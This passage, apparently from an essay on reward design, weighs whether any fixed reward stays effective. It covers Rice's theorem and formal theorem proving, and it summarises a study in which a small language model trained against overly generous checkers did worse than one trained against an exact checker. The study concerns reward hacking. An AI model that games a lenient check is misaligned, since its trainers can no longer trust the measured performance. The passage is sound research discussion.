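The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and developers can write programs that are easy to verify. It also applies only to precisely defined properties, so it has no bearing on whether a property matches anyone's intent.

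A correctly stated theorem is a fixed reward, and if the kernel is sound, even a much stronger prover can earn it only by proving the theorem. The claim that no fixed reward remains effective is therefore too broad. It is more convincing for tasks such as designing a website, where users may not know what they want until they see something they dislike.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes another task with an exact reward. A small language model had to explain decisions made by rules written as code, so a program could check both the decision and the reason for it. The experiments compared this exact check with seven flawed ones, such as checking only the outcome or using a language model as judge. In every repetition, training on one overly generous check led to worse true performance than training on the exact one, and a second led to even worse performance.
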